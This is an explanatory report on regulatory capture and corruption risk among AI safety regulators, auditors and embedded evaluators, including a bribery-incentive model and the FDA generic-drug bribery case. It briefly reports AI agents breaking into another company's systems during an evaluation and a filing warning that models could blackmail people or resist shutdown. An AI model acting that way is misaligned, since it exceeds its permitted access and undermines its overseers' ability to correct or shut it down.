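# Regulatory capture and corruption risk in AI safety regulators and auditors

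## What are capture and corruption, and who oversees AI developers?

Regulatory capture and corruption are two ways in which the people who oversee an industry can come to serve someone other than the public. In artificial intelligence, a few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models and are known as frontier developers. A growing number of public and private overseers check whether these companies keep the dangers of their models under control, and some of these overseers work inside the companies they assess. An overseer can fail because it has too few staff or because the law is badly written, but also because someone with a stake in the outcome has improperly influenced it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people often equate capture with corruption, influence or any regulatory failure.

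### Four terms and four cases

Corruption is the abuse of an entrusted position for private gain, a definition close to the one in Transparency International's *What is corruption?*. It need not change policy, so an inspector who takes money and then rules as he would have anyway is still corrupt. Bribery is narrower and means an illegal payment or favour given in exchange for a particular decision. The recipient need not hold public office. The United Nations convention against corruption lists offences instead of giving a general definition, and a teaching module from UNODC, the UN's crime office, shows that they include bribery in the private sector. National law decides how far that offence reaches, but in principle bribery covers a private AI auditor as well as a civil servant.

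Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its oversight away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen without anyone breaking a law. In political capture, politicians steer a regulator for their own ends and against its legal purpose.

If a developer pays an auditor to write that a model could not carry out a cyberattack, when in tests it could, that is bribery, and the auditor is corrupt. It is not yet capture, because one false report on one model does not change the aims of the wider oversight system.

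Suppose a trade association sends a short-staffed agency a finished draft of a rule on reporting safety incidents, and the agency issues it almost unchanged. No money changes hands. If the association deliberately exempted the incidents that the public most needs to hear about, the rule is a product of capture. If the draft makes a good rule, the association has simply helped the agency. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, also accept that some industry participation is inevitable and even desirable, because companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack.

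Capture is harder to identify when an honest regulator sees only the industry's data. Suppose she reasons carefully and clears a model, but every test result she has came from its developer. Wei and colleagues count "information management", the selective sharing or withholding of information, among fifteen mechanisms of industry influence. If the developer picked those results to get that ruling, it has captured her without her noticing. From outside, this looks the same as a case where the developer handed over everything it had and nobody else had run any tests. The ruling may still be wrong in that case, but the developer didn't steer it.

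Finally, suppose a regulator finishes a critical report on a developer, and a minister orders her to suppress it because the government's economic plans depend on that company. This is political capture, even if the company never asked for the order. If the company did ask, it is also regulatory capture through the minister, and if it paid him, it is corruption as well. Ministers may lawfully set an agency's priorities, but this order is political capture because it works against the agency's legal purpose.

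Scholars disagree about whether bribes and job offers count as capture. *Regulatory Capture*, a law-journal article, classes bribes, threats to deny reappointment and promises of a later career as corruption, not capture. It describes capture as an attitude in the regulator, a constant state of "being persuaded" by who is speaking. Wei and colleagues include gifts, bribes and the revolving door (the movement of staff between overseers and the companies they oversee) among the mechanisms of capture, though they then set bribes aside as less relevant to the United States. Their broader usage is easier to apply. A promised job may be legal and can still distort oversight just as a payment can. Under this usage, corruption and capture overlap, since a steady stream of bribes is one way to capture a regulator.

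### Stigler: regulation as something industries buy

The best-known account of how industries come to steer regulation is George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He described a market in which regulation is supplied and demanded. He did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

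The demand for regulation comes from industries that want to use the state's power to coerce, which no company has. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold down substitutes or promote complementary products, and price-fixing. Cash is often the least attractive because newcomers would share it. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally content with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to split that with every new refinery.

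Politicians supply regulation that favours industries because parties need votes and resources, and industries can provide both. The costs are spread across everyone else, so a voter who loses a few dollars to an import quota has no reason to spend time learning about it. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to support a replacement who will grant them.

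Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half of the variation between states. A second test, on when states began to license various occupations, gave much weaker results, which Stigler conceded were "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article, and its main example is the famous line about industries acquiring regulation.

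Stigler's practical advice has aged better. Economists of his day often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American transport regulator, for favouring the railways. Stigler thought it useless to preach to the commissioners. To get a different commission, critics would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". This treats capture as a problem of incentives, which is why it matters so much how overseers are appointed and paid.

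Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators who speak of capture in debates about AI mean Stigler's version, in which established companies back strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Later scholarship also covers companies weakening the rules or their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. The 17 policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about capture that leaves AI with weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that gives some goals too much weight. Corrosive capture is the more direct threat to safety oversight.

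### A stricter test, and degrees of capture

Stigler told economists to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss think this made capture far too easy to find, because every regulation moves money around and a search for winners always succeeds. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would favour the railways more as it aged. The letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as evidence that capture occurred.

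Their own definition requires that industry direct regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards itself, by its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest.
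3. Show that the industry intended the shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss set a high bar for demonstrating capture. They say the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, probably comes closest to meeting it. Stigler had noted that the board let in no new trunk airline after 1938, but Carpenter and Moss question the proof of industry intent and action even in this case. They accept that their test may miss real capture, but judge that mistaken claims of capture are currently far more common.

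The public interest is hard to define for AI because people disagree about how to trade safety against speed or openness. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests statutes as one possible yardstick, with capture occurring when special interests move policy away from what the legislature intended. This works tolerably where there is a statute, as in the European Union, but badly where an industry has succeeded in preventing one, which is one of the outcomes that the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared.

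Carpenter and Moss also grade capture by its harm. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with the policy and agency completely replaced. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. Because this test looks only at results, an agency could aim wholly at pleasing its industry and still be only weakly captured. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is far less common. Their cases come mostly from established American agencies, so this is only a starting guess for AI. An auditor who softens every report but still gets the worst flaws fixed would be weakly captured. But people rely on audits for confidence, and if clean reports lead governments and customers to drop their own precautions,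 a captured auditor could well be worse than none.

### The overseers

A public regulator has legal power over developers and can demand documents or impose fines. The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has this role for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The EU budget funds the office. The Commission appoints its leadership and could reorganise the office, but only the EU's legislators could repeal its powers. In October 2026, the United States had several state laws on independent evaluation but only proposals at the federal level, including the FRONTIER AI Act, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

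Government testing institutes examine AI models but have no power to compel anyone. The two best known are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), in Britain's science ministry. Taxpayers fund both, and the parent ministry can replace the leadership or redirect the work. A developer can also, in effect, redirect the work, because an institute has little beyond the public product to test if the company stops sharing models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with both as voluntary.

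An auditor hired by a developer depends on that developer for both the work and the fee. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when developers give assessors non-public information, they typically do so under custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI says that its outside testers use their own methods. This helps, but a developer could still choose what testers examine and whether they can publish the results.

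An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, approved by government, that judges whether a developer controls its risks adequately. It therefore answers to the government as well as to its customer. In September 2026, California enacted a scheme under which the state's Government Operations Agency approves IVOs, but the law does not require developers to use one. There is no settled answer on who should pay for IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues want a fund that separates the company's money from the choice of evaluator.

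Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff, but the developer decides whom to let in. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to a TechCrunch report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications, apart from removals in narrow categories such as customer data. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, on terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers weaker than the company's earlier promise. Payment arrangements vary, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories,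 rules out payment only if it depends on the findings. The letter also rules out ownership ties and other significant business between evaluator and developer.

An international inspector would check AI developers, or the states that host them, on behalf of a treaty's members. No such body exists for AI. It would be modeled on arms control, where member states fund an inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and a state can escape inspection by leaving the treaty.

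The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator (European AI Office) | European Commission | EU budget | EU legislators; the Commission can reorganise the office |
| Government testing institute (CAISI, AISI) | Parent ministry | Taxpayers | Parent ministry; a developer can withdraw its cooperation |
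| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, by not renewing the contract |
| Licensed IVO | Government approves it; who assigns it to a developer varies by scheme | Unsettled: company fees or a common fund | The approving body, by withdrawing approval; the customer, where use is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluator (METR at Anthropic) | Developer | Varies: the developer, or the evaluator's own funders | Developer, within the terms of the agreement |
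| International inspector | None exists for AI; treaty members would appoint it | Treaty members | Treaty members; a state could leave |

### Why AI overseers depend on the companies they oversee

Developers appear in the last column of this table more often than their formal powers would suggest because they control what overseers need to do their work. A food inspector can buy food and send it to a laboratory. Anyone can similarly query a released AI model, but the answers reveal little about how the company trained it, what earlier versions did, or how staff use unreleased models internally. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught this because the problem arose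 much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with the staff and existing contractors of frontier developers. Members of the two groups often know each other and share a view of which AI risks matter, so an evaluator may overlook the same things as the company even without pressure. An overseer also needs computing power on a scale that few public bodies own to repeat a large test, or to retrain a model and see where a behaviour came from. This work also requires the model's internal parameters, which the developer keeps. To protect against capture, Wei and colleagues recommend public AI infrastructure and more technical capacity in government.

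Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to grade how much an audit can establish under these conditions. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest could the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible. By that assessment, every audit of a frontier developer so far has depended to some degree on trusting the developer.

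Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators should be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. The rule is sensible, but it would be hard to follow for an auditor whose next contract depends on the company that withheld the information.

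## What does a developer gain from lenient oversight, and when does bribery pay?

A developer mostly gains time from a lenient overseer. If an evaluator asks for another month of tests, or a regulator wants a safeguard rebuilt before launch, the new model earns nothing while competitors sell theirs. Leniency also spares the developer the cost of rebuilding the safeguard and can keep an embarrassing result from customers, journalists and courts.

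### A developer's options

A developer that faces a demanding overseer can comply and accept the cost and delay. It can hide the problem by omitting a bad test result or never running the test. It can lobby for a weaker rule, which is legal and can outlast any single decision, but lobbying is slow and also benefits competitors. It can build goodwill with overseers through contracts, invitations and hints of a future job, without asking for anything in particular, or it can bribe one of them. It can also move the work to another country or keep the model out of a market with strict rules.

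A government that blocks one of these routes makes the others more attractive. Very large fines, for example, discourage hiding violations but also give a developer a reason to leave, particularly if it fears a fine for something it didn't do. Increasing the chance of catching violations also discourages hiding them, without adding to the burden on developers who comply.

Bribery is rarely a developer's first choice, because hiding a result needs no accomplice outside the company and building good relations with the overseer carries little legal risk. A bribe makes commercial sense mainly when the overseer already knows about the problem, the rule will not change in time, and the market is too valuable to abandon.

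### What a month is worth

Anthropic's filings for a stock-market listing provide better numbers for the value of time. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) covers the first prospectus, which reported $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. An amended filing reported roughly $17 billion for the third quarter alone, according to press coverage excerpted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). That is about $185 million a day over the quarter's 92 days.

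A developer that holds back one model for a month loses less than a month's revenue, because customers keep paying for its older models. The loss depends heavily on rivals, since some customers will switch permanently if a competitor releases something better in the meantime. Developers may also fear losing ground in the race to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also reads the filing as a refusal to slow down alone. This is a critic's summary of a long legal document, but a company that holds such a view would count a month's delay as lost ground.

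A stock market listing further increases what a developer could lose from a bad safety finding. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic was aiming to list in November at a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If a bad safety finding shortly before the sale took 1% off the lower figure, the existing owners would lose $15 billion on paper. Staff who hold shares, including those who deal with evaluators, would bear part of that loss.

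But a listing also makes concealment riskier, because American securities law makes a company liable for omitting material facts from its prospectus. According to a press account quoted by Tsai, Anthropic's filing warns that its models could blackmail people or resist shutdown. Investors can dismiss a general warning more easily than a specific failed test on the next product, so developers are still tempted to keep the failed test quiet.

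The proposed fines are small next to these sums. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. That maximum is about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. A developer that skipped one required assessment for 30 days would owe up to $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, and an order that interrupted sales would cost the developer far more than the fine.

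Liability and reputational damage are harder to estimate. After a serious accident, victims might sue for more than any fine, but a developer can't pay more than it owns, so it gives the largest possible harms too little weight. Concern for its reputation deters a developer only if customers would find out what happened.

### Reasons to want a strict overseer

A developer can also gain from oversight that it cannot influence. A bank or a hospital has no good way to test a frontier model for dangerous flaws, and it may pay more for one that a credible auditor has passed. A clean report is worth more from an auditor who sometimes fails models than from one who passes everything, so a developer with a sound model has a reason to hire a tough auditor. A developer that suspects its model would fail has a reason to prefer a lenient one, so demand for leniency is probably strongest among the developers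 of the most dangerous models.

Depending on how legislators draft them, strict rules can also burden smaller rivals more than large companies, which is the form of capture Stigler described. The FRONTIER Act would exempt most small rivals from independent verification, because it would require it only of developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

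*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a less obvious benefit of lenient oversight. One company builds a general-purpose AI system, a second adapts it for a particular use, and they share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance. If a weak safety standard applies only to the second company, the first can spend less on safety because the second must make up the shortfall. The final product can then be less safe than it would be without regulation. If suitable standards apply to both companies, each can rely on the other's investment, and both can end up better off than they would be without regulation.

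Laufer and colleagues assume that safety earns money and that the regulator enforces the standard strictly. The second assumption matters here because a developer gains from a common standard when it binds everyone, and a rival who can buy an exemption destroys that gain. Each developer may therefore prefer strict oversight of the rest of the industry and lenient oversight of itself.

### The bribery condition

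Suppose a developer is considering bribing an overseer, and both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome in money. Let B be the bribe and p the chance that someone detects it. The overseer's job is worth R to him, counting future pay and pension above what he could earn elsewhere. If caught, he loses the job and suffers a sanction worth S, such as a fine or a prison term.

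An honest overseer keeps R. One who takes the bribe has B, keeps the job with probability 1 − p, and suffers the sanction with probability p. He gains from accepting if

B + (1 − p)R − pS > R, which simplifies to B > p(R + S).

For the developer, let G be the gain from leniency and F its own sanction if caught. It comes out ahead if

G > B + pF.

Some bribe will therefore satisfy both parties whenever

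G − pF > p(R + S).

The left side is the most the developer would pay, and the right side is the least the overseer would take.

Suppose that a lenient decision saves a developer of Anthropic's size a 30-day delay that would have cost it 5% of its revenue in that time. With revenue of $185 million a day, G is about $277 million. Suppose also that p is 10%, R is $0.5 million, S is $2 million and F is $500 million. Only the revenue figure comes from a real company's accounts, and the other numbers are illustrative assumptions.

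The overseer's threshold is then 10% of $2.5 million, or $250,000. The developer's ceiling is $277 million minus $50 million, or about $227 million, which is roughly 900 times what the overseer would need. The table shows how far each variable would have to move, with the others held constant, before the deal stopped paying.

| Variable | In the example | Where the deal stops paying |
|---|---|---|
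| Chance of detection, p | 10% | About 55% |
| Developer's sanction, F | $500 million | About $2.8 billion |
| Overseer's job and sanction, R + S | $2.5 million | About $2.3 billion |
| Developer's gain, G | $277 million | About $50 million |

Nobody can threaten an individual with a loss of $2.3 billion, and if the government doubled the value of the overseer's job, his threshold would rise only from $250,000 to $300,000. Deterring the developer is more feasible. A legislature could impose a sanction of $2.8 billion, which equals about fifteen days of Anthropic's revenue. Combining a sanction with better detection is more realistic still. With a 25% chance of detection, a sanction of about $1.1 billion would be enough.

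Requiring more people to agree also helps deter bribery, because each extra accomplice might expose it. If eight people had to take part and each added an independent 10% chance of exposure, the overall chance would be about 57%. At that level, the expected sanction alone would exceed the developer's gain.

In this example, the bribe stops paying if less than about 18% of the lost revenue would have been profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was around 10% in the first half of 2026, according to a press account that Tsai quotes, and at that margin the bribe would lose money. But that average includes the cost of developing future models, and an extra month of sales from a finished model probably earns a higher margin.

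The condition shows when a corrupt deal would be profitable, but most people who could profit from one still don't make it. Many overseers would refuse any sum, and a developer cannot know in advance which ones would report an offer. Neither side could go to court if the other broke the deal. These obstacles may explain why companies so often prefer legal favours, even where a bribe would be cheap.

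### Pay, pensions and hidden evidence

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed two ways to keep enforcers honest. One was to monitor them and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would be a real loss. The other was to give them a share of the compensation they recover for victims.

The first remedy weakens towards the end of a career. An official about to retire has little future salary to lose, so a pension that he forfeits on dismissal has to take its place. The higher pay and pension would attract more applicants than there are jobs, so Becker and Stigler suggested that recruits pay an entrance fee, which the employer returns through that pay and pension if they stay honest. In practice, lower pay early in a career can serve the same purpose. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and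 Marcus, 2020) applies the same reasoning to American police officers, whose pensions give them a lot to lose.

A forfeitable pension raises R in the bribery condition. With a 10% chance of detection, an overseer must stand to lose ten times the bribe to be deterred. A government could put $500,000 at stake to deter a $50,000 bribe, but it could not do the same for the sums a frontier developer could afford. Better pay and pensions protect against petty corruption and may also make an official less eager for a job in the industry, but they are not enough on their own in AI. They also do little to deter a private evaluator on a short contract, who has no public pension to lose.

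If inspectors instead receive a share of the penalty, their reward can grow with the size of the violation. An inspector who would receive 10% of a $2 billion penalty has a strong reason to report the violation. But he also has a reason to invent violations, or to extort innocent companies by threatening to accuse them. A court or another independent body therefore needs to check each claim.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, moved the analysis from bribery to information. In their model, a company knows whether its costs are low, but the legislature doesn't. A regulator sometimes obtains proof of low costs, which he can conceal but not forge. If he conceals it, the legislature allows the company enough money to cover high costs. The company keeps the difference and can share some of it with the regulator, in cash or as a future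 job.

Laffont and Tirole find two ways to prevent a company from buying a regulator's silence. The legislature can pay the regulator at least as much for producing evidence as the company would be willing to pay him to withhold it. It can also change the rules so that the company gains less from concealment. In their setting, this means covering more of the company's actual costs, which weakens its incentive to become efficient even if no bribe is ever paid. They also conclude that an industry has most influence over a regulator when it wants information withheld, because a regulator who cannot forge evidence can help only by withholding it.

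An AI evaluator with proof of a dangerous capability is in much the same position. They can leave a result out of a report, narrow its wording or stop testing before the proof is complete. The comparison holds best for tests that others could repeat. It holds less well for judgements about whether a safeguard is good enough, because an evaluator can slant their opinion in either direction. Laffont and Tirole studied payments to companies with private knowledge of their costs, so their exact results don't apply to safety.

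Their second remedy suggests a practical step, reducing G. A regulator could do this by letting a developer release a model to a small group of customers while the remaining tests ran, so that a favourable ruling would save the developer less time. In the worked example, shortening the delay from 30 days to five would be just enough to make the bribe unprofitable. The drawback is that a dangerous model would reach some users sooner.

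### Bribes for speed at the FDA

The closest well-documented case of officials selling faster reviews comes from US drug regulation. In the late 1980s, a small division of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed applications for generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones. Companies lost sales when approval was delayed, and the division's chemists controlled how quickly each application moved.

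In late 1987 some companies noticed that certain competitors were getting faster reviews. According to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell’s departure from Congress maybe it is time to reflect* (2014), the FDA would not investigate without proof. One company then hired a private investigator, who searched a suspect's household rubbish and found enough to start an inquiry. The consultancy sells training on the subject, but the account's author dealt with the congressional investigators while at the FDA.

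By July 1989, seven of the division's 30 chemists and consumer information officers had received or accepted offers of illegal gratuities, according to Congressman John Dingell, whose remarks appear in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*. The table draws on Pink Sheet's later coverage of the trials. The details of Jan Sturm's payments come from another Pink Sheet report, and those of Walter Kletch's come from an FDA notice (1994).

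| Person | Position | Payment | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Chang | FDA review chemist | Took over $78,000 | One year's work release, $10,000 fine, probation, 1,000 hours of community service |
| Jan Sturm | FDA consumer safety officer | Took $30,000 | 60 days' work release, $5,000 fine |
| Walter Kletch | FDA review chemist | Took two $500 gift certificates | 30 days' work release |
| Raju Vegesna | President, American Therapeutics | Gave over $60,000 to four FDA staff | Two years in jail, but he left for India before serving them |
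| Ashok Patel | Senior vice-president, Par | Gave $3,500 to two FDA chemists | One-year suspended sentence, $150,000 fine |

The sums are not always certain. A separate FDA notice (1994) puts Patel's payment to a branch chief at about $4,500. Prosecutors also relied on the offence of accepting an illegal gratuity, which does not require proof that the payment bought a decision. The exchange was clear in Sturm's case, where $20,000 was for speeding up one application and the other $10,000 was for information about brand-name drugs coming off patent.

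The recipients of the bribes could help a company without approving a bad drug. The health department's inspector general found that the FDA could favour a company by assigning its applications to fast chemists, and punish a competitor by assigning slower ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA’s Generic-Drug Reviews Criticized*. Each review might look normal on its own. Some companies also committed fraud in their applications. Bolar, for example, emptied a brand-name drug into its own capsules and then compared the brand with itself. Lachman Consultants maintains that there was no apparent threat to public health, although hundreds of applications were withdrawn.

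The case of Marvin Seife, the head of the division, is more ambiguous. A drug executive testified that he had raised a stalled application with Seife over lunch in December 1987 and had agreed to fund lobbying for a plan that would have raised Seife's standing at the agency. The FDA approved the application thirteen days after the lunch, and the executive eventually paid the lobbying firm $6,000. Seife said he thought the plan was "goofy" and the lunch inappropriate, and his lawyer attacked the witness's credibility. The jury convicted Seife of perjury for denying meals with industry, but did not find that he had sold an approval. Dingell's committee had praised him for helping its investigation. Even after a full trial, it can be very hard to tell whether a company has bribed an official or only courted him.

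According to Lachman Consultants, 22 companies and 70 individuals were eventually convicted, with over $50 million in fines. These totals include fraud as well as bribery. In the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, the U.S. Congress found "significant corruption" and ordered a permanent ban from the industry for individuals convicted of drug-related federal felonies. Such a ban adds a lot to S for a chemist whose skills are worth most to drug companies.

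The FDA enforced it unevenly. *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), by the minority staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, reported that 71 individuals had been banned in over fifteen years, 32 of them from this scandal, and no companies. The FDA also lifted the permanent ban on David Brancato, another of the convicted chemists, letting him return to the industry about 20 years later because he had helped prosecutors, according to Retraction Watch's *Former FDA chemist who admitted taking bribe wins back right to work* (2015).

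The bribes were very small. If disgrace and a lost career would have cost Kletch even $200,000, then $1,000 in gift certificates was worth taking only if he put the chance of detection below 0.5%. He may have believed it was that low, or never made the calculation. The companies had little more to fear. American Therapeutics, whose president had given out over $60,000, paid a $1 million fine, according to Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred*. Stronger monitoring and a forfeitable pension might well have stopped bribes on this scale.

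AI oversight resembles the FDA's generics division in that a small number of specialists would control something worth a great deal to companies that are racing each other. But a generic-drug reviewer handled many routine files with little outside attention, while a frontier developer releases only a few major models a year and several people usually work on each evaluation. A secret favour should therefore be harder to arrange. However, it could also be harder to detect. The FDA scheme was exposed because competitors could compare approval dates. An AI company could notice that a rival's model had cleared review unusually fast, but it could not see that an evaluator had dropped a bad result from the report, and it might not complain if it hoped for the same treatment.

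No public record as of November 2026 documents the bribery of an AI overseer. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since the bribed FDA reviewers went undetected for so long. A better reason to think such bribery is rare is that few AI overseers have so far had the power to delay a release, so developers have had little to gain from bribing them. That would change if governments required approval from a regulator or licensed verifier before launch.

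## How do AI companies influence policy, and is it capture?

Most of what AI companies do to shape policy is legal. They lobby, fund research, sponsor events and explain their technology to officials. Two studies describe this activity in detail, one based on what experts said they had seen and the other on a count of what journalists had reported. Neither measured how far the companies got the policies they wanted, which a finding of capture would require.

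### What experts described

Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024. They found their experts through published lists, web searches, referrals and the staff pages of relevant institutions. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. This kept company messaging out of the answers, but also meant no insider could correct mistaken accounts of what the companies wanted.

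Interviewees feared weak rules, such as an exemption for particular companies or a law that moved duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. One described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act through a broad open-source exemption and a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Some also feared poor enforcement. One recalled that technology companies had broken existing rules for up to ten years because enforcers neither understood the systems nor had the capacity to act.

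The interviewer then showed the experts a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies warn that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China, or offer their own safety policies as a model for the law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying through trade associations |
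| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and provide computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of training data and publicise favourable uses |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to well-known executives and to the engineers who build the models |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host events with news outlets |

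Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. The channels experts named most often work through ideas, information and access. For instance, a company can set the agenda by keeping the discussion on technical details, where it has far more data than any official. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A company can also influence academia without changing anyone's mind, by funding researchers who already agree with it. Each researcher is sincere, but their side of the debate has more money and better equipment.

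Industry has more access to policymakers than other groups do, according to figures that Wei and colleagues collected from other sources. Industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. In the same year, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

The interview counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The interviewer also supplied the list and asked only about harmful influence. Even so, most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy was already captured.

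### What journalists reported

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, started from news coverage and from research on tobacco, oil and drug companies. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in companies they oversee
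- market influence, such as setting technical standards through an industry consortium
- evasion of the law, including bribery and retaliation against whistleblowers
- influence over research and public debate, such as exaggerating what a technology can do

The team then applied the list to 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from its own collection and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage of three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. These periods covered the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and no mechanisms in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label that one of them still thought poorly supported.

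The researchers found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. Attempts to shape research and public debate were the most common category. Evasion of the law came second, mostly cases where companies disregarded antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour law or interpreted it in contentious ways. In 49 articles, the researchers also found a story that justified industry's position, most often a claim that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or a complaint about red tape (15).

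A news sample can't show how common each mechanism is. Journalists hear about lawsuits and public speeches more easily than about private meetings. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the result depends heavily on the source. The researchers also kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained certain words, including "antitrust", which made legal disputes more likely to enter the sample.

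Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture on their own. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but this is capture only if the company also influences how officials respond. "Government adopting industry framing" is another of the 27 mechanisms, though a minister may repeat an industry argument because she already believed it. Birhane and colleagues say they can't show whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than their data support.

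Both studies found that efforts to shape the debate were more prominent than payments. Interviews and news articles have different weaknesses, so this agreement is some evidence for the finding. However, both teams were looking for harmful influence, and neither had a comparable measure of helpful influence.

### Cultural capture

Companies can influence an overseer without offering anything of value. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) opens with the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. While the case was under way, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that supported the bank's position. A regulator might do this because its officials want a bribe or a future job, or because they see the matter as bankers do.

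Kwak calls this cultural capture. As ProMarket summarises his argument, regulators may decide for reasons other than material self-interest or the policy beliefs they consciously hold. The three reasons he describes are that people more readily accept a view from someone they regard as one of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social network.

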